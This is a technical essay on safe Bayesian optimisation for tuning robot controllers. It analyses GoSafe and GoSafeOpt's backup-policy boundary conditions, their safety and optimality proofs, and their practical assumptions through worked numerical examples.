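With several constraints, the same pair must satisfy this inequality for each of them. The left-hand side is the margin a_s is certain to have over its whole trial from x0, if the confidence bounds are valid. The right-hand side is the most this margin can shrink, both because the system is in x instead of the stored state x_s and because it can move by up to the one-step bound Ξ before the next measurement.

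If no pair satisfies the condition, the computer switches to the stored policy with the largest guaranteed margin at x:

$$a_s^* = \arg\max_{(a_s, x_s)\, \in\, B_n} \big[\, l_n(a_s) - L_x\,\|x - x_s\| \,\big].$$

For several constraints, the smallest of the margins counts. Ξ doesn't appear in this formula because the backup policy takes over immediately.

Between trials, GoSafeOpt calculates the lower bounds, so during a trial it only has to calculate distances to stored states. The computation per distance grows linearly with the number of state variables. The one-step bound also replaces the distance η that Baumann and colleagues had to choose by judgement.

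The boundary condition draws a ball of radius l(a_s)/L_x - Ξ around each stored state. All states from one rollout have balls of the same size, so the balls form a tube around the trajectory. The states in which a trial may continue are the union of these balls:

$$X_n^s = \bigcup_{(a_s,x_s)\, \in\, B_n} \Big\{\, x : \|x - x_s\| \le \frac{l_n(a_s)}{L_x} - \Xi \,\Big\}.$$

A global step finishes without interruption exactly when all its measured states lie in this set. The set never shrinks, because GoSafeOpt only adds backups and the lower bounds never fall. A policy with a guaranteed margin below L_x Ξ has no ball. The algorithm initially uses a lower bound of 0 for an unmeasured safe seed, so the seed has no ball and the algorithm needs some local steps before global ones can succeed.

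In the running example, suppose time is in seconds and the computer measures the state every 0.01 seconds. Within the safety limits, the state moves fastest when a = -1.2 and x = -0.5, at a speed of 1 + 6.76 × 0.5 = 4.38. It therefore moves by at most 0.0438 between measurements, so Ξ = 0.044 is a valid bound. As before, L_x = 1 and measurements are exact.

The local phase finds a = 1, which has a margin of 0.30 and passes through the states from 0 to 0.20. The balls around these states have a radius of 0.30 - 0.044 = 0.256. A trial may therefore continue between -0.256 and 0.456, and the computer switches as soon as it measures a state above 0.456.

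After its first stage, GoSafe had backups only up to 0.28 in this example, and it needed trials from other starting states to reach 0.48. GoSafeOpt's backups reach further than 0.28 because it measures distances from the nearest point on the trajectory, here 0.20, while GoSafe measured them from the starting state, 0. More rollouts wouldn't raise GoSafeOpt's limit of 0.456, because a policy that settles at c has a margin of 0.5 - c, so its tube always ends at c + (0.5 - c) - 0.044 = 0.456.

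This works so well because L_x = 1 describes the system exactly. If the engineer had chosen the more cautious L_x = 2, the tube around the trajectory of a = 1 would end at 0.306.

### Three cases of the safety proof

Sukhija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 - δ, the state satisfies ḡ(x(t)) ≥ 0 at every moment of every trial. As with GoSafe, the rest of the argument is deterministic if the confidence bounds hold. Local steps are safe for the same reason as in SafeOpt, so the new part of the proof is about global steps. Let x_k be the state at the k-th measurement of a global-step trial.

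Consider first the time before a switch. If the trial passed the check at x_k, some stored pair (a_s, x_s) satisfied the boundary condition there, and

$$\begin{aligned} g(a_s, x_k) &\ge g(a_s, x_s) - L_x\,\|x_k - x_s\| \\ &\ge g(a_s, x_0) - L_x\,\|x_k - x_s\| \\ &\ge l_n(a_s) - L_x\,\|x_k - x_s\| \ \ge\ L_x\,\Xi. \end{aligned}$$

The first line is the Lipschitz bound. The second uses inheritance, which holds because x_s lies on a safe trajectory of a_s. The third uses the lower confidence bound and then the boundary condition.

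Until the next measurement, the state moves by at most Ξ, which can reduce this margin by at most L_x Ξ. So g(a_s, x(t)) stays at least 0 between measurements. As in GoSafe's proof, ḡ(x(t)) must then also be at least 0, even though the computer isn't running a_s.

Now suppose that the check fails at x_k, so the computer switches to a backup policy. At the previous measurement, x_{k-1}, some pair still satisfied the condition. The state has moved by at most Ξ since then, and therefore

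$$l_n(a_s) - L_x\,\|x_k - x_s\| \ \ge\ l_n(a_s) - L_x\,\big(\|x_{k-1} - x_s\| + \Xi\big) \ \ge\ 0.$$

At least one stored policy thus has a guaranteed margin of 0 or more at x_k. The computer picks the policy with the largest guaranteed margin, which must also be at least 0, so by the Markov property this policy keeps the system safe from x_k for the rest of the trial. If the check fails at the first measurement, there is no earlier one to rely on, but the system is in x0, where every stored policy is safe to start.

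The remaining case is a trial without a switch. It passed the check at every measurement, so the first argument covers the whole trial, and ḡ was never negative. Only one policy ran from x0, so g(a) is at least 0 and the setting belongs in the safe set. Raising l(a) to 0 is also correct, so the confidence bounds are still valid when the next trial begins, and the same proof applies to that trial.

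This proof assumes that the computer measures the state exactly. Sukhija and colleagues extend the method to noisy measurements. For example, if every measured state is within ν of the true one, replacing Ξ with Ξ + 4ν in the boundary condition is enough. The added 4ν accounts for two effects of measurement error: the state can appear to move up to 2ν farther between two measurements than it did, and a stored state can appear up to 2ν closer than it is when the computer chooses the backup.

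### Crossing the gap in the running example

In the example, the safe set covers the right-hand side after the local phase. GoSafeOpt then tries a = -1.2, which is the most uncertain setting under a typical kernel because it is farthest from all the measurements. The state rises to 0.148 and stays there, far below the limit of 0.456, so the trial finishes and the setting enters the safe set.

The search has now crossed the gap without certifying any setting inside it. The trial at a = -1.2 also gave a margin of 0.352, so local steps can expand from there. Successive steps certify the settings up to -0.93, -0.72, -0.58, -0.52 and -0.506, approaching the edge of the gap at -0.5. None of these settings is better than a = -1.2.

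Further global steps test settings inside the gap, such as a = 0. The computer measures 0.451 after 0.60 seconds and lets the trial continue. At 0.61 seconds it measures 0.457 and switches to a = 1, which has a guaranteed margin of 0.30 - 0.257 = 0.043 at this state. The state then falls back towards 0.20.

The state moved by only 0.005 between those two measurements, while the boundary condition allowed for 0.044. The reserve is larger because Ξ must cover the fastest movement any policy can cause anywhere within the limits. The reserve also stops some safe trials. The setting a = -0.51 settles at 0.490, which is within the safety limit, but after 1.31 seconds the state passes 0.456 and the computer switches to a backup. The same happens for all settings between -0.546 and -0.5.

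These interruptions do little harm here. Once the search has found a = -1.2, local steps certify -0.51 in the fifth round of expansion without a global step. But if the parameter range ended at -0.54 instead of -1.2, every safe setting on the left would settle above 0.456. The computer would interrupt each of them, and the search would never find the region.

Measuring more often reduces the reserve. With a measurement every 0.001 seconds, Ξ could be 0.0044, the limit would rise to 0.4956, and the trial of a = -0.51 would finish. With a measurement every 0.1 seconds, the state could move by up to 0.318 between measurements. That is more than the margin of the best backup on the right-hand side, so every global step would fail the first check.

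Finishing the search also takes many trials. With a grid spacing of 0.01, the gap contains about 100 settings. GoSafeOpt must try each one before it can stop, because an interrupted trial gives no measurement that could rule out neighbouring settings. With three parameters and 100 values for each, an unsafe region that fills a tenth of the space contains 100,000 settings.

### Fixed numbers of steps per phase

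In their experiments, Sukhija and colleagues ran a fixed number of local steps and then a fixed number of global steps, instead of running each phase to the end. They returned to local steps early if a global step found a new safe setting. If the global steps found nothing, the next local phase was shorter. On the real arm, each round had at most 20 local and 5 global steps, within a total of 50 trials. The two simulated tasks had 200 trials each, with at most 30 or 100 local steps and 10 global steps per round.

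This change doesn't affect safety, because the proof works with any list of backups and any valid lower bounds, whether or not the local phase has finished. The guarantee of finding the best discoverable setting also still holds if the total number of trials is unlimited. The cap of 50 or 200 trials removes this guarantee, because the search may run out of trials before it finds or fully explores the best region.

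In return, the search can find a second region before refining its knowledge of the starting region. It can also jump between two parts of a connected region when expansion through a narrow neck would take too long. In the running example with a limit of 1.01, for instance, expansion with coarse measurements got stuck at a = 0.05, but a single global step to a = -1.2 would reach the other side.

If the local phase is too short, however, the global steps may fail because the lower bounds are still low. Suppose measurements in the running example are noisy and GoSafeOpt has only established a margin of 0.10 for a = 1. If that is the only backup, the computer switches to it above 0.256, which interrupts a trial of a = -0.6. A second trial can finish once further measurements have raised the lower bound close to 0.30, but the first has used up one of a limited number of trials.

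Sukhija and colleagues tested this trade-off on a simple simulated system with one parameter and two separate safe regions. They ran the search 20 times from the worse region, with 20 trials per run. The search converged faster with five local steps per round than with ten, because it explored the better region earlier. With only one local step and up to ten global steps, it got stuck at a poor setting. All trials were safe in every variant.

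### A simplified boundary condition

The second practical change reduces the number of stored states that the computer has to compare with the current one. It sorts the backups by their lower bounds into an interior set with a large margin and a marginal set with a smaller one:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{interior:} &\quad l_n(a_s) \ge \eta_u, \\ \text{marginal:} &\quad \eta_l \le l_n(a_s) < \eta_u. \end{aligned}$$

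Backups with a margin below η_l play no part in the check. The trial may continue while the state is within a distance d_u of an interior state or within a smaller distance d_l of a marginal one. This check is at least as strict as the original if

$$d_u \le \frac{\eta_u}{L_x} - \Xi, \qquad d_l \le \frac{\eta_l}{L_x} - \Xi.$$

The simplified check interrupts more safe trials because it treats every margin in a group as the smallest allowed in that group. In the running example, with η_u = 0.25 and a = 1 as the only backup, the backup's margin of 0.30 now counts as 0.25, so d_u is 0.206 and the computer switches above 0.406. This threshold is just low enough to interrupt a = -0.6, which finished under the original rule. Sukhija and colleagues accept that they lose the guarantee of finding the optimum because of this extra caution, but maintain that safety is unaffected if the distances are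 chosen suitably.

The simplified method can also choose a backup without a safety guarantee, because it takes the policy stored with the nearest state in either set, even if another policy has a larger guaranteed margin. Suppose the nearest interior state is 0.207 away and has a margin of 0.25, while a marginal state with a margin of 0.10 is only 0.15 away. With L_x = 1, the interior state's policy still has a guaranteed margin of 0.043 at the current state, but the marginal state's policy has none. The safety proof still holds if the engineer uses the original formula for choosing the backup, or also limits d_u to η_l/L_x - Ξ.

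The published wording of the simplified check is ambiguous. It could also mean that the state must be near both an interior state and a marginal (barely safe) one. The nearest policy would then always be safe, but the computer would interrupt trials just because no marginal state was nearby, which doesn't fit Sukhija and colleagues' explanation.

The version they ran also differs from the theory in how it sets the size of the balls. The computer records the whole trajectory, so it can calculate a separate margin g(a, x_k) for every state. They fitted a Gaussian process to pairs of parameters and states, and used its lower bound for each stored pair in place of l(a_s). This can make the balls larger, for example after the arm has passed the obstacle and moved away from it.

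A Gaussian process becomes slow with thousands of data points. Each trial added 50 to 100 points, and whenever there were more than 1,000, the software kept a random sample of 500, favouring points with lower bounds near zero. Discarding stored pairs doesn't make a backup policy less safe, but it can shrink the set of states in which a trial may continue, and the optimality proof assumes that this set never shrinks.

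Sukhija and colleagues also set d_u and d_l through the kernel rather than calculating them from L_x and Ξ. They required a covariance of at least 0.90 or 0.94 between the current state and a stored one. For the Gaussian kernel they used on the real arm, these thresholds correspond to distances of about 0.46 and 0.35 lengthscales. Each state variable had its own lengthscale, so positions and velocities could count differently. In the simulated reaching task, a difference of 2.5 in velocity counted as much as a difference of 0.3 in position.

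The researchers used a simulator to find a range for β, the kernel's settings and the way of measuring distance in the boundary condition. They then fixed β and fine-tuned the kernel's settings and the distance measure in controlled safe trials on the robot. The arm delivered 250 state measurements per second, but the computer checked the boundary condition only 100 times per second, so the one-step bound has to cover 10 milliseconds of movement rather than 4. The safety theorem applies to such an implementation only if the chosen distances are no larger than L_x and Ξ allow, which an engineer without a model of the arm can't easily verify.

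## Which optimum the guarantees cover

Baumann et al. and Sukhija et al. present their methods as ways to find the safe global optimum, the best safe setting anywhere in the search range. Their theorems guarantee this only if the states the system passes through meet a condition that an engineer usually can't check before the search.

### GoSafe's larger reachable set

SafeOpt finds the best setting in the reachable set, up to the precision ε. GoSafe's guarantee has the same form, but its reachable set also includes what global steps can add. Let R_ε(S) be one round of certified expansion, now applied to pairs of settings and starting states, and let ∂ denote the border at which the computer intervenes. One round of expansion and global steps then gives

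$$R^{\text{glob}}_\epsilon(S) = R_\epsilon(S) \cup \{\, (a,x) : (a',x) \in S \text{ for some } a', \text{ and the rollout of } a \text{ from } x \text{ never touches } \partial R_\epsilon(S) \,\}.$$

Repeating this from the safe seed gives the full set. Baumann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 - δ, GoSafe finds a setting whose performance is within ε of the best in this set for trials that start at x0.

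A corollary guarantees that GoSafe finds a setting within ε of the true optimum if the optimum's rollout from x0 never touches the border of the full set. This means the search must be able to learn a backup policy for every state on that path, with a small margin. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can fail because the optimal policy may briefly drive the system out of the area that the search can learn safely, in which case GoSafe interrupts the trial.

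The corollary's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the objective in the running example favoured weak control, so that a = -0.52 was the best setting. With this setting the state settles at 0.480, on GoSafe's border, so a global step to it would always end early. But a global step to a = -1.2 succeeds, and ordinary expansion from there certifies -0.52. The theorem therefore covers this optimum, although the corollary doesn't.

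### Discoverable settings in GoSafeOpt

Sukhija and colleagues call a setting discoverable at iteration n if certified expansion can reach it from some part of the safe set S_n. They prove that if the safe global optimum a* is discoverable at some iteration, then with probability at least 1 - δ, GoSafeOpt always recommends a setting within ε of it after a finite number of trials.

The premise does most of the work here. If the optimum is discoverable, the search already has a foothold in the right region, and SafeOpt's own theorem covers the rest. The difficult part is getting the foothold, which a separate lemma addresses. It requires an uncertified setting a_far with two properties:

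- every measured state of its rollout from x0 lies in the set where the boundary condition lets a trial continue;
- certified expansion from a_far alone can reach a*.

Sukhija and colleagues state that SafeOpt can discover the optimum later only if it is discoverable at the start. In a demonstration in *BOATS* (2024), SafeOpt misses the minimum of a test curve because the minimum lies in a second safe region. SafeOpt could have found it if the safe seed had included points nearby. A successful global step supplies such a point during the search.

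The statement about SafeOpt is slightly too strong if taken literally. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove only that SafeOpt never goes beyond what it could reach with perfect measurements. If some measurements are more precise than ε, the search may get through a narrow neck that the guarantee doesn't cover, but it still can't cross a gap.

GoSafe and GoSafeOpt can thus both cross a gap only if some policy on the far side moves through states for which the search already has a backup. GoSafe looks for such states, while GoSafeOpt has backups only for states near its safe rollouts. The system, the seed, the precision and the grid determine GoSafe's reachable set before the first trial, whereas what GoSafeOpt can discover depends on which rollouts it collects and how tight its lower bounds become.

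### A safe region that stays hidden

Suppose that in the running example every controller with a negative a first pushes the state down to -0.4 and then lets it rise towards 1/k(a) as before. (A one-dimensional state can't reverse direction under a fixed rule, so these controllers need a memory of whether the state has reached -0.4. The setting a = 1 doesn't use this memory, so its safety still depends only on x.) With a = -1.2, the state stays between -0.4 and 0.4 and settles at 0.148. This setting is still safe and still the best one.

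GoSafeOpt never finds it. With a = 1 as the backup, a trial may continue only between -0.256 and 0.456, as before. The computer interrupts the trial of a = -1.2 at the first measurement below -0.256, and it interrupts the trials of every other setting on the left too. The search ends with a = 1 and an offset of 0.20. More frequent measurements wouldn't help, because even continuous measurement would move the lower limit only to -0.30.

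The backup a = 1 would have worked, since it brings the state safely from -0.4 back up to 0.20. But GoSafeOpt has only run it from 0, and the Lipschitz bound doesn't extend the backup's known margin as far as -0.4. The theorem still holds, because a = -1.2 never becomes discoverable. The engineer gets no warning, because the list of interrupted trials mixes these safe settings with the unsafe ones from the gap.

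GoSafe would find the region because its second stage certifies a = 1 for starting states down to -0.48, so a trial that dips to -0.4 finishes without touching the border. The hybrid method that Sukhija and colleagues suggest for future work would need only one extra trial. That trial, running a = 1 from -0.28, would move GoSafeOpt's lower limit to -0.456.

In general, GoSafe can also learn about the states along GoSafeOpt's rollouts, because a policy's margin never falls along its own safe rollout. If the margin is large enough for the grid, GoSafe can certify the policy state by state along the whole rollout.

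GoSafe has a further advantage because its global steps can start from other states. For example, a car might start 60 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second. The known safe settings, which serve as the backup, brake at 4 metres per second squared and need 50 metres to stop. Other settings, separated from these by an unsafe gap, coast until the car is 30 metres from the wall and then brake at 8. They are also safe and stop the car with 5 metres to spare, but a trial from the normal start is cut short because the backup has to take over about 50 metres from the wall, before the hard braking begins. GoSafe can instead try a late-braking setting at 10 metres per second. The backup needs only 12.5 metres to stop at that speed, so the trial can finish. GoSafe can then certify the same setting for higher starting speeds until it reaches 20.

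Neither method can reach a separate safe region if every policy in that region enters states with no known backup, whatever starting state the search uses.

### One suitable policy is enough

The optimum's own rollout may leave the states with known backups, as long as the rollout of another policy in its region stays within them. Suppose the dip in the previous example grows steadily from 0.2 at a = -0.9 to 0.4 at a = -1.2. A trial of a = -0.9 now stays above -0.256, settles at 0.236 and finishes. Its margin of 0.264 certifies settings down to -1.10. Measuring there gives a margin of 0.167, which is enough to certify -1.2. GoSafeOpt then runs the best setting as a local step, without checking the boundary condition, and the state dips safely to -0.4.

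A region found by a global step can also help the search reach another, even if none of its own settings performs well. In the earlier case, where every setting on the left dips to -0.4, suppose there is also a third safe region whose policies dip only to -0.2 and settle at 0.20. These policies have a margin of 0.30, so once GoSafeOpt has measured one of them accurately, trials may continue down to -0.456. GoSafeOpt then rechecks its interrupted trials, removes the left-hand settings from the list and tries them again, and this time the trials finish.

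### Do good policies visit familiar states?

Sukhija and colleagues argue that the condition holds in many practical cases, because optimal and near-optimal policies tend to visit states similar to those that other safe policies visit. They offer this as an empirical observation and don't prove it.

It is plausible when the task prescribes the movement. In one of the simulated tasks, the robot arm has to stay within a distance ζ of a given path. A policy that follows the path exactly has a margin of ζ. If L_x is 1, trials may continue anywhere within ζ - Ξ of the path, which includes almost every safe state. The argument is weaker with a less accurate policy or a larger L_x. If the margin is ζ/2 and L_x is 2, the distance shrinks to ζ/4 - Ξ, and a safe trial can easily stray farther than that.

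The argument fails when there are several different ways to do the task. Suppose an obstacle is 20 centimetres wide and all known policies pass it on the left with 10 centimetres to spare. A policy that passes on the right with the same clearance follows a path 40 centimetres from theirs at the obstacle. The known backups cover at most 10 centimetres around their own paths, so the computer interrupts the trial.

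A pendulum swing-up has a similar problem. If the known policies leave the pendulum hanging almost still, GoSafeOpt has no backups for the fast swings that bring it upright. Different gaits of a walking robot also involve different leg positions and speeds, and Baumann and colleagues mention walking as a case where learning can end in local optima. In *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023) safely tuned one motion controller for several gaits, but tuning gains for a known gait is easier than discovering a new gait through a global step.

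Research on reinforcement learning also gives reason for doubt. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, point out that policies with similar rewards can behave very differently in complex problems. Their algorithm, which uses distances between states to measure how much policies differ, found several distinct strategies in every environment they tested. The method in *Multiple Plans are Better than One* (2020) looks for sets of near-optimal policies that differ in the states they visit and the actions they take. The method in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) rewards policies for visiting different parts of the state space.

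All three works show that two policies can both perform well and still visit different states. They look for this variety on purpose, so they don't show how often it occurs when an engineer tunes two or three gains. For GoSafeOpt, it matters in practice whether at least one policy in the better region stays close to the known rollouts. An engineer with a simulator can check this roughly by simulating policies from both regions and comparing their states.

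Wendl and colleagues deal with the same difficulty in their convergence proof for SOOPER by assuming a backup policy whose expected cost from any state is no higher than that of the best policy. They also assume that the best policy stays strictly below the cost budget, though it may come arbitrarily close.

### How many trials the guarantee may take

Both methods converge after a finite number of trials because there are finitely many settings and neither method repeats an interrupted trial until it has learned better backups. If a suitable setting exists, the search will eventually reach it.

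The guarantee doesn't say how soon. In the worst case, the search tries every unsuitable setting first. For GoSafe, Baumann and colleagues prove that if anything reachable remains, the safe set must grow within a number of trials equal to

$$N + (\text{number of uncertified pairs}),$$

where N is the number of trials that local exploration needs to reach the precision ε. Suppose half of the 64 million pairs in the earlier example with four state variables are uncertified. At one trial a minute, the global trials alone could take 61 years. GoSafeOpt has only 400 settings to consider in the same problem. If half of them are uncertified, one pass takes at most 200 global trials, or a little over three hours.

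One pass may not be enough, because each discovery can lead the search to retry interrupted settings. If every pass adds only one setting and all the others must be retried, 200 uncertified settings require up to 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100 global trials, which would take two weeks at the same pace. The search normally needs far fewer, because local steps certify many of the neighbours of each discovery.

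Finding a new region can also take far fewer trials than completing the search. In the original running example with a grid spacing of 0.01, about 170 settings are uncertified after the local phase, and 66 of them would finish a trial without interruption. Even choosing uncertified settings at random would find one of these 66 after two or three trials on average. If only 1% of the uncertified settings were suitable, it would take about 100 trials.

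When GoSafeOpt runs out of settings to try, no remaining setting can pass the boundary condition with the backups collected so far. This doesn't prove that the recommended setting is the best safe one, because the search would end the same way if a better setting lay in a safe region it had not found.

### A 2025 paper that seems to disagree

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, write that "we cannot hope to discover disconnected safe policies", because finding them would require running policies that might be unsafe. They say the best any algorithm can guarantee is to explore everything connected to the known safe policies. Andreas Krause co-wrote both this paper and the one on GoSafeOpt, which was designed to find disconnected safe regions.

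The two papers study different problems. Prajapat and colleagues consider a drone or racing car that learns its dynamics during one continuous run, without returning to a starting state for a new trial. The vehicle only executes plans that are safe under every model of the dynamics that still fits the data, and each plan must end in a known safe set. GoSafeOpt does run policies it hasn't certified as safe, but it monitors them as they run. Both papers therefore accept that a search can't cross a gap by running only policies it has already certified.

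The two papers also define "disconnected" differently. For Sukhija and colleagues, the gap lies between settings of a. For Prajapat and colleagues, a policy can use a different rule at each time step, and two policies are connected if one can change continuously into the other while remaining safe, which allows many more connections. In the original running example, a controller can mix the commands of a = 1 and a = -1.2 in any proportion. As the proportion changes, the gain k rises from 5 to 6.76, and the controller remains safe throughout. The two settings are therefore connected under Prajapat and colleagues' definition, though disconnected under Sukhija and colleagues'.

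The same is true of many settings that GoSafeOpt finds. Suppose a single backup covers the whole rollout of a new setting. Then running the new setting for h measurement intervals, followed by the backup, is a safe plan for every h. Gradually replacing the backup's command in the next interval with the new setting's command turns the plan for h into the plan for h + 1. Every mixture of the two commands is safe because the boundary condition allows for any movement up to Ξ. A continuous series of safe plans therefore leads from the backup to the new setting. If these plans also meet the 2025 paper's requirements on margins and on ending in the safe set, the new setting belongs to that paper's connected set.

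So the two positions are mostly compatible, but they could conflict if different backups cover different parts of the rollout. The series of plans may then break where one backup replaces another, and GoSafeOpt might find a policy that is disconnected even in the 2025 sense. If so, the claim about what any algorithm can guarantee would be too strong for a system that restarts from x0 after each trial.

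The approach of Prajapat and colleagues can in turn find policies that GoSafeOpt misses. In the hidden-region example, it is safe to push the state down to -0.4 and then switch to a = 1. An agent that had learned the dynamics accurately enough could certify that this plan is safe before running it, and then find the better controllers on the left.

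## What the methods assume about the system

SafeOpt treats a trial as a black box, so its safety proof needs no assumptions about what happens during it. In a global step, GoSafe and GoSafeOpt have to check mid-trial whether switching to an old policy could still keep the system safe, so they make further assumptions about the machine, its sensors and the switch. Sukhija and colleagues write that their guarantees depend on the assumptions and that these are hard to verify in practice. If one of the added assumptions is false, a trial can be unsafe even if every confidence bound is correct.

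### Sensors that show the whole state

The boundary condition uses the distance between the current state and a stored one. If the sensors miss part of the state, this distance can be zero for two very different situations. For example, suppose the car from earlier has a backup policy that brakes at 4 metres per second squared. In a safe trial, it was moving at 12 metres per second when it was 30 metres from the wall, then braked and stopped 18 metres later. In a new trial, it reaches the same point at 20 metres per second. If the computer measures only the distance to the wall, the two states look identical and the trial continues. Even if the backup took over at that point, the car would need 50 metres to stop and would hit the wall at almost 13 metres per second.

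Many machines measure only positions, and the computer estimates velocities from the differences between readings. If each reading can be off by 0.1 millimetres and a new one arrives every 4 milliseconds, the estimated velocity can be off by 50 millimetres per second. Averaging over more readings reduces this error but makes the estimate lag behind the true velocity.

Sukhija and colleagues answer the problem of noisy measurements with a lemma. Let y be the measured state and y_s the measured version of a stored one, and suppose that each measurement error is at most d/2 with probability at least √(1 - δ₂). The computer then lets a trial continue only if

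$$l_n(a_s) \ \ge\ L_x\,\big(\|y - y_s\| + \Xi + d\big).$$

The two errors together can change the distance by at most d, so the true states satisfy the original condition with probability at least 1 - δ₂. This requires a larger reserve and adds a second failure probability to δ.

The lemma covers a single comparison with a single stored state. A ten-second trial with 100 checks per second has 1,000 checks. At each one, the computer searches for the stored state that fits best, which favours states whose errors make them look closer than they are. A safer condition is that all errors stay within d/2 at once, which over 50 such trials covers 50,000 measurements. For a single variable with Gaussian noise, d/2 must then be about 5.2 standard deviations to keep the total extra risk at 1%, compared with 2.8 for one comparison. Choosing the backup also relies on noisy distances and needs another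 d, which is why the earlier rule for bounded errors added 4ν (2d if ν = d/2).

### A future that depends only on the present state

The inheritance proof shows that a policy that was safe after passing through a state will be safe from that state again. The conclusion fails if something outside the measured state affects what happens next.

The controller's own memory is a common example. Many controllers include an integrator, which adds up past errors in order to cancel a constant disturbance. With an integrator z, a controller for the running example could give

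$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1 - x - z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = 2x.$$

Starting from x = 0 and z = 0, x rises to 0.448 and then returns to zero in a few shrinking oscillations. The rollout is safe because x stays below the limit of 0.5, so the computer stores x = 0.448 as a state with a backup. When x reached 0.448, z was 0.55. Suppose an untested policy later brings the system to x = 0.448 and the computer starts the backup with z = 0. Then x rises to 0.56 and exceeds the limit, even though the measured state matched the stored one exactly.

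The papers on GoSafe and GoSafeOpt don't discuss this case, but it is easy to fix. The integrator exists only in software, so the computer can store z with each state and restore that value when it switches. With z at 0.55, the state would not exceed 0.448.

A moving target causes the same problem, and it occurs in GoSafeOpt's own experiments. The appendix gives the arm's controller as

$$u = -K\,(x - x_{\text{des}}(k)) + \text{compensation terms},$$

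where the target x_des moves with the time step k. In the simulated reaching task, the target slides along a straight line from the start to the goal. On the real arm, it moves along a path near a wall. In both tasks the state consists of six numbers, the position and velocity of the arm's hand, and doesn't include the target's current position. The same six numbers can therefore lead to different futures, so strictly speaking neither task satisfies the assumption. Sukhija and colleagues don't mention this.

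Their simulated path-following task includes the target's progress in the state, but this progress barely affects the check in the practical boundary condition. Progress runs only from 0 to 1, and its lengthscale is evidently 10, the last of the seven listed for the state. The start and end of the path are therefore only 0.1 lengthscales apart. A state at the start and an otherwise identical state at the end have a kernel value of 0.995, far above the condition's thresholds of 0.90 and 0.94.

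The harm this can do depends on the path. Suppose the path goes up 30 centimetres and then 30 centimetres to the right, around the corner of a block. A good backup policy keeps the hand close behind the target, but with a weak, untested policy the hand has barely left the start when the target reaches the end of the path. If the hand then drifts sideways and the computer switches to the backup policy, the hand is pulled straight towards the target, through the block. On a straight path without obstacles, the same mistake would probably be harmless. The computer could avoid the mistake by moving the target back to where it was when the hand passed through the stored state under the backup policy.

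Hidden conditions in the machine are harder to deal with. If commands take 50 milliseconds to reach the motors, the commands already on their way are part of the state. The computer can include them, but at 100 commands per second and seven joints they add 35 numbers to the state. A new trial will rarely match a stored state in all of them. Motor temperature is even harder to account for because many motors have no temperature sensor. A backup policy that worked with cold motors in the first trial may be too weak when they are hot in the fiftieth. The engineer can let the motors cool between trials or rerun old backups from time to time.

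An engineer can use data from safe trials to check whether the measured state is incomplete. The engineer finds two moments when the same policy was running in nearly the same measured state and compares what happened next. If the results differ by more than noise and L_x allow, the state is incomplete. Similar results are weaker evidence that the state is complete, because a hidden condition may have been the same both times.

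The proofs also assume that the system is deterministic. Suppose the disturbance in the running example is constant during a trial but varies between 0.9 and 1.1 from one trial to the next. A rollout of a = 1 with a disturbance of 0.9 settles at 0.18 with a margin of 0.32, but with a disturbance of 1.1 the margin is only 0.28. The lower bound l must allow for this spread, because a single rollout includes only one of the possible disturbances. Sukhija and colleagues assume that their model of measurement noise covers the effect of noisy state readings on the controller's commands. This can account for scatter in the measured margins, but an individual trial may still not repeat a stored one.

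### How far the state can move between measurements

The proof uses the one-step bound Ξ to show that the system stays safe until the next measurement, and that some backup still works if the check fails at that measurement.

A cautious bound costs opportunities. In the running example, Ξ = 0.044 is valid for measurements every 0.01 seconds, and with a = 1 as the backup the computer switches above 0.456. An engineer who is less sure of the system's top speed might choose 0.15. The switching point then falls to

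$$0.20 + 0.30 - 0.15 = 0.35.$$

On the left-hand side, the computer now interrupts all safe settings between -0.68 and -0.5, an interval about four times as wide as the earlier one of -0.546 to -0.5. If the parameter range ended at -0.68, the search would miss the left-hand region completely. With any Ξ above 0.30, every global step would fail its first check.

If the bound is too small, the state can pass the safety limit during a trial. Suppose the engineer uses Ξ = 0.044, but a fault in the sensor software lets only every tenth measurement through. In a trial of a = 0, the computer reads 0.451 after 0.6 seconds. This is below 0.456, so the trial continues. By the next reading, 0.1 seconds later, the state has moved by 0.052 to 0.503, beyond the limit. In general, if the state can move by Ξ' between measurements, the guaranteed margin can fall to L_x(Ξ - Ξ'), which is negative whenever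 Ξ' exceeds Ξ.

Sukhija and colleagues concede that estimating the bound can be difficult. They suggest using simulators, simple physical models or controlled experiments, for example with the safe seed. Experiments with the seed are safe but can mislead, because the bound must hold for every policy the search might try and a typical seed barely moves the robot. An engineer who measures only how the robot moves under the seed will probably choose a bound that is too small for high gains.

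The machine's physical limits are a better starting point because they apply whatever the policy does. If a hand can move at up to 2 metres per second and accelerate at up to 10 metres per second squared, then in 10 milliseconds its position changes by at most 2 centimetres and its velocity by at most 0.1 metres per second.

The proof works with a weaker assumption than the papers make. Ξ only has to cover the untested policy's movement, and only in states where the check lets the trial continue. In the running example, every trial starts at zero and rises at a speed of at most 1, so Ξ = 0.01 would be enough and the computer could wait until 0.49. But an engineer without a model wouldn't know this.

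Measuring more often normally reduces Ξ, but not for a machine that collides with things. When a walking robot's foot strikes the ground at 2 metres per second, its velocity drops to zero almost instantly, so the velocity bound must be at least 2 metres per second at any practical measurement rate. Such jumps also undermine Baumann and colleagues' proof for GoSafe, which assumes Lipschitz-continuous dynamics so that the state can't jump across the border of the safe set.

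### How strongly the margin depends on the starting state

A stored state rarely matches the current one exactly. The constant L_x bounds how much a backup's margin can shrink because of the difference. It is probably the hardest constant to know, especially for systems close to losing stability.

Suppose that angles up to 0.5 radians are safe for the pendulum with a weak motor. The motor can catch the pendulum from rest at 0.1999 radians with a margin of 0.30. From rest at 0.2001 radians, the pendulum passes 0.5 after about 1.7 seconds even at full torque. A difference of 0.0002 radians removes the whole margin, so L_x must be at least 1,500. Any smaller difference across the limit of what the motor can catch would also remove it, so no finite L_x is valid for all future time.

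A valid L_x exists if trials have a fixed length T, but it can be very large. At full torque, a difference between two starting angles grows by a factor of cosh(5T), with T in seconds, so L_x must be at least 74 for a one-second trial and about 11,000 for a two-second trial. With a margin of 0.30 and L_x = 11,000, the ball around each stored state has a radius of less than 0.00003 radians, even before subtracting Ξ, so a global step could not finish.

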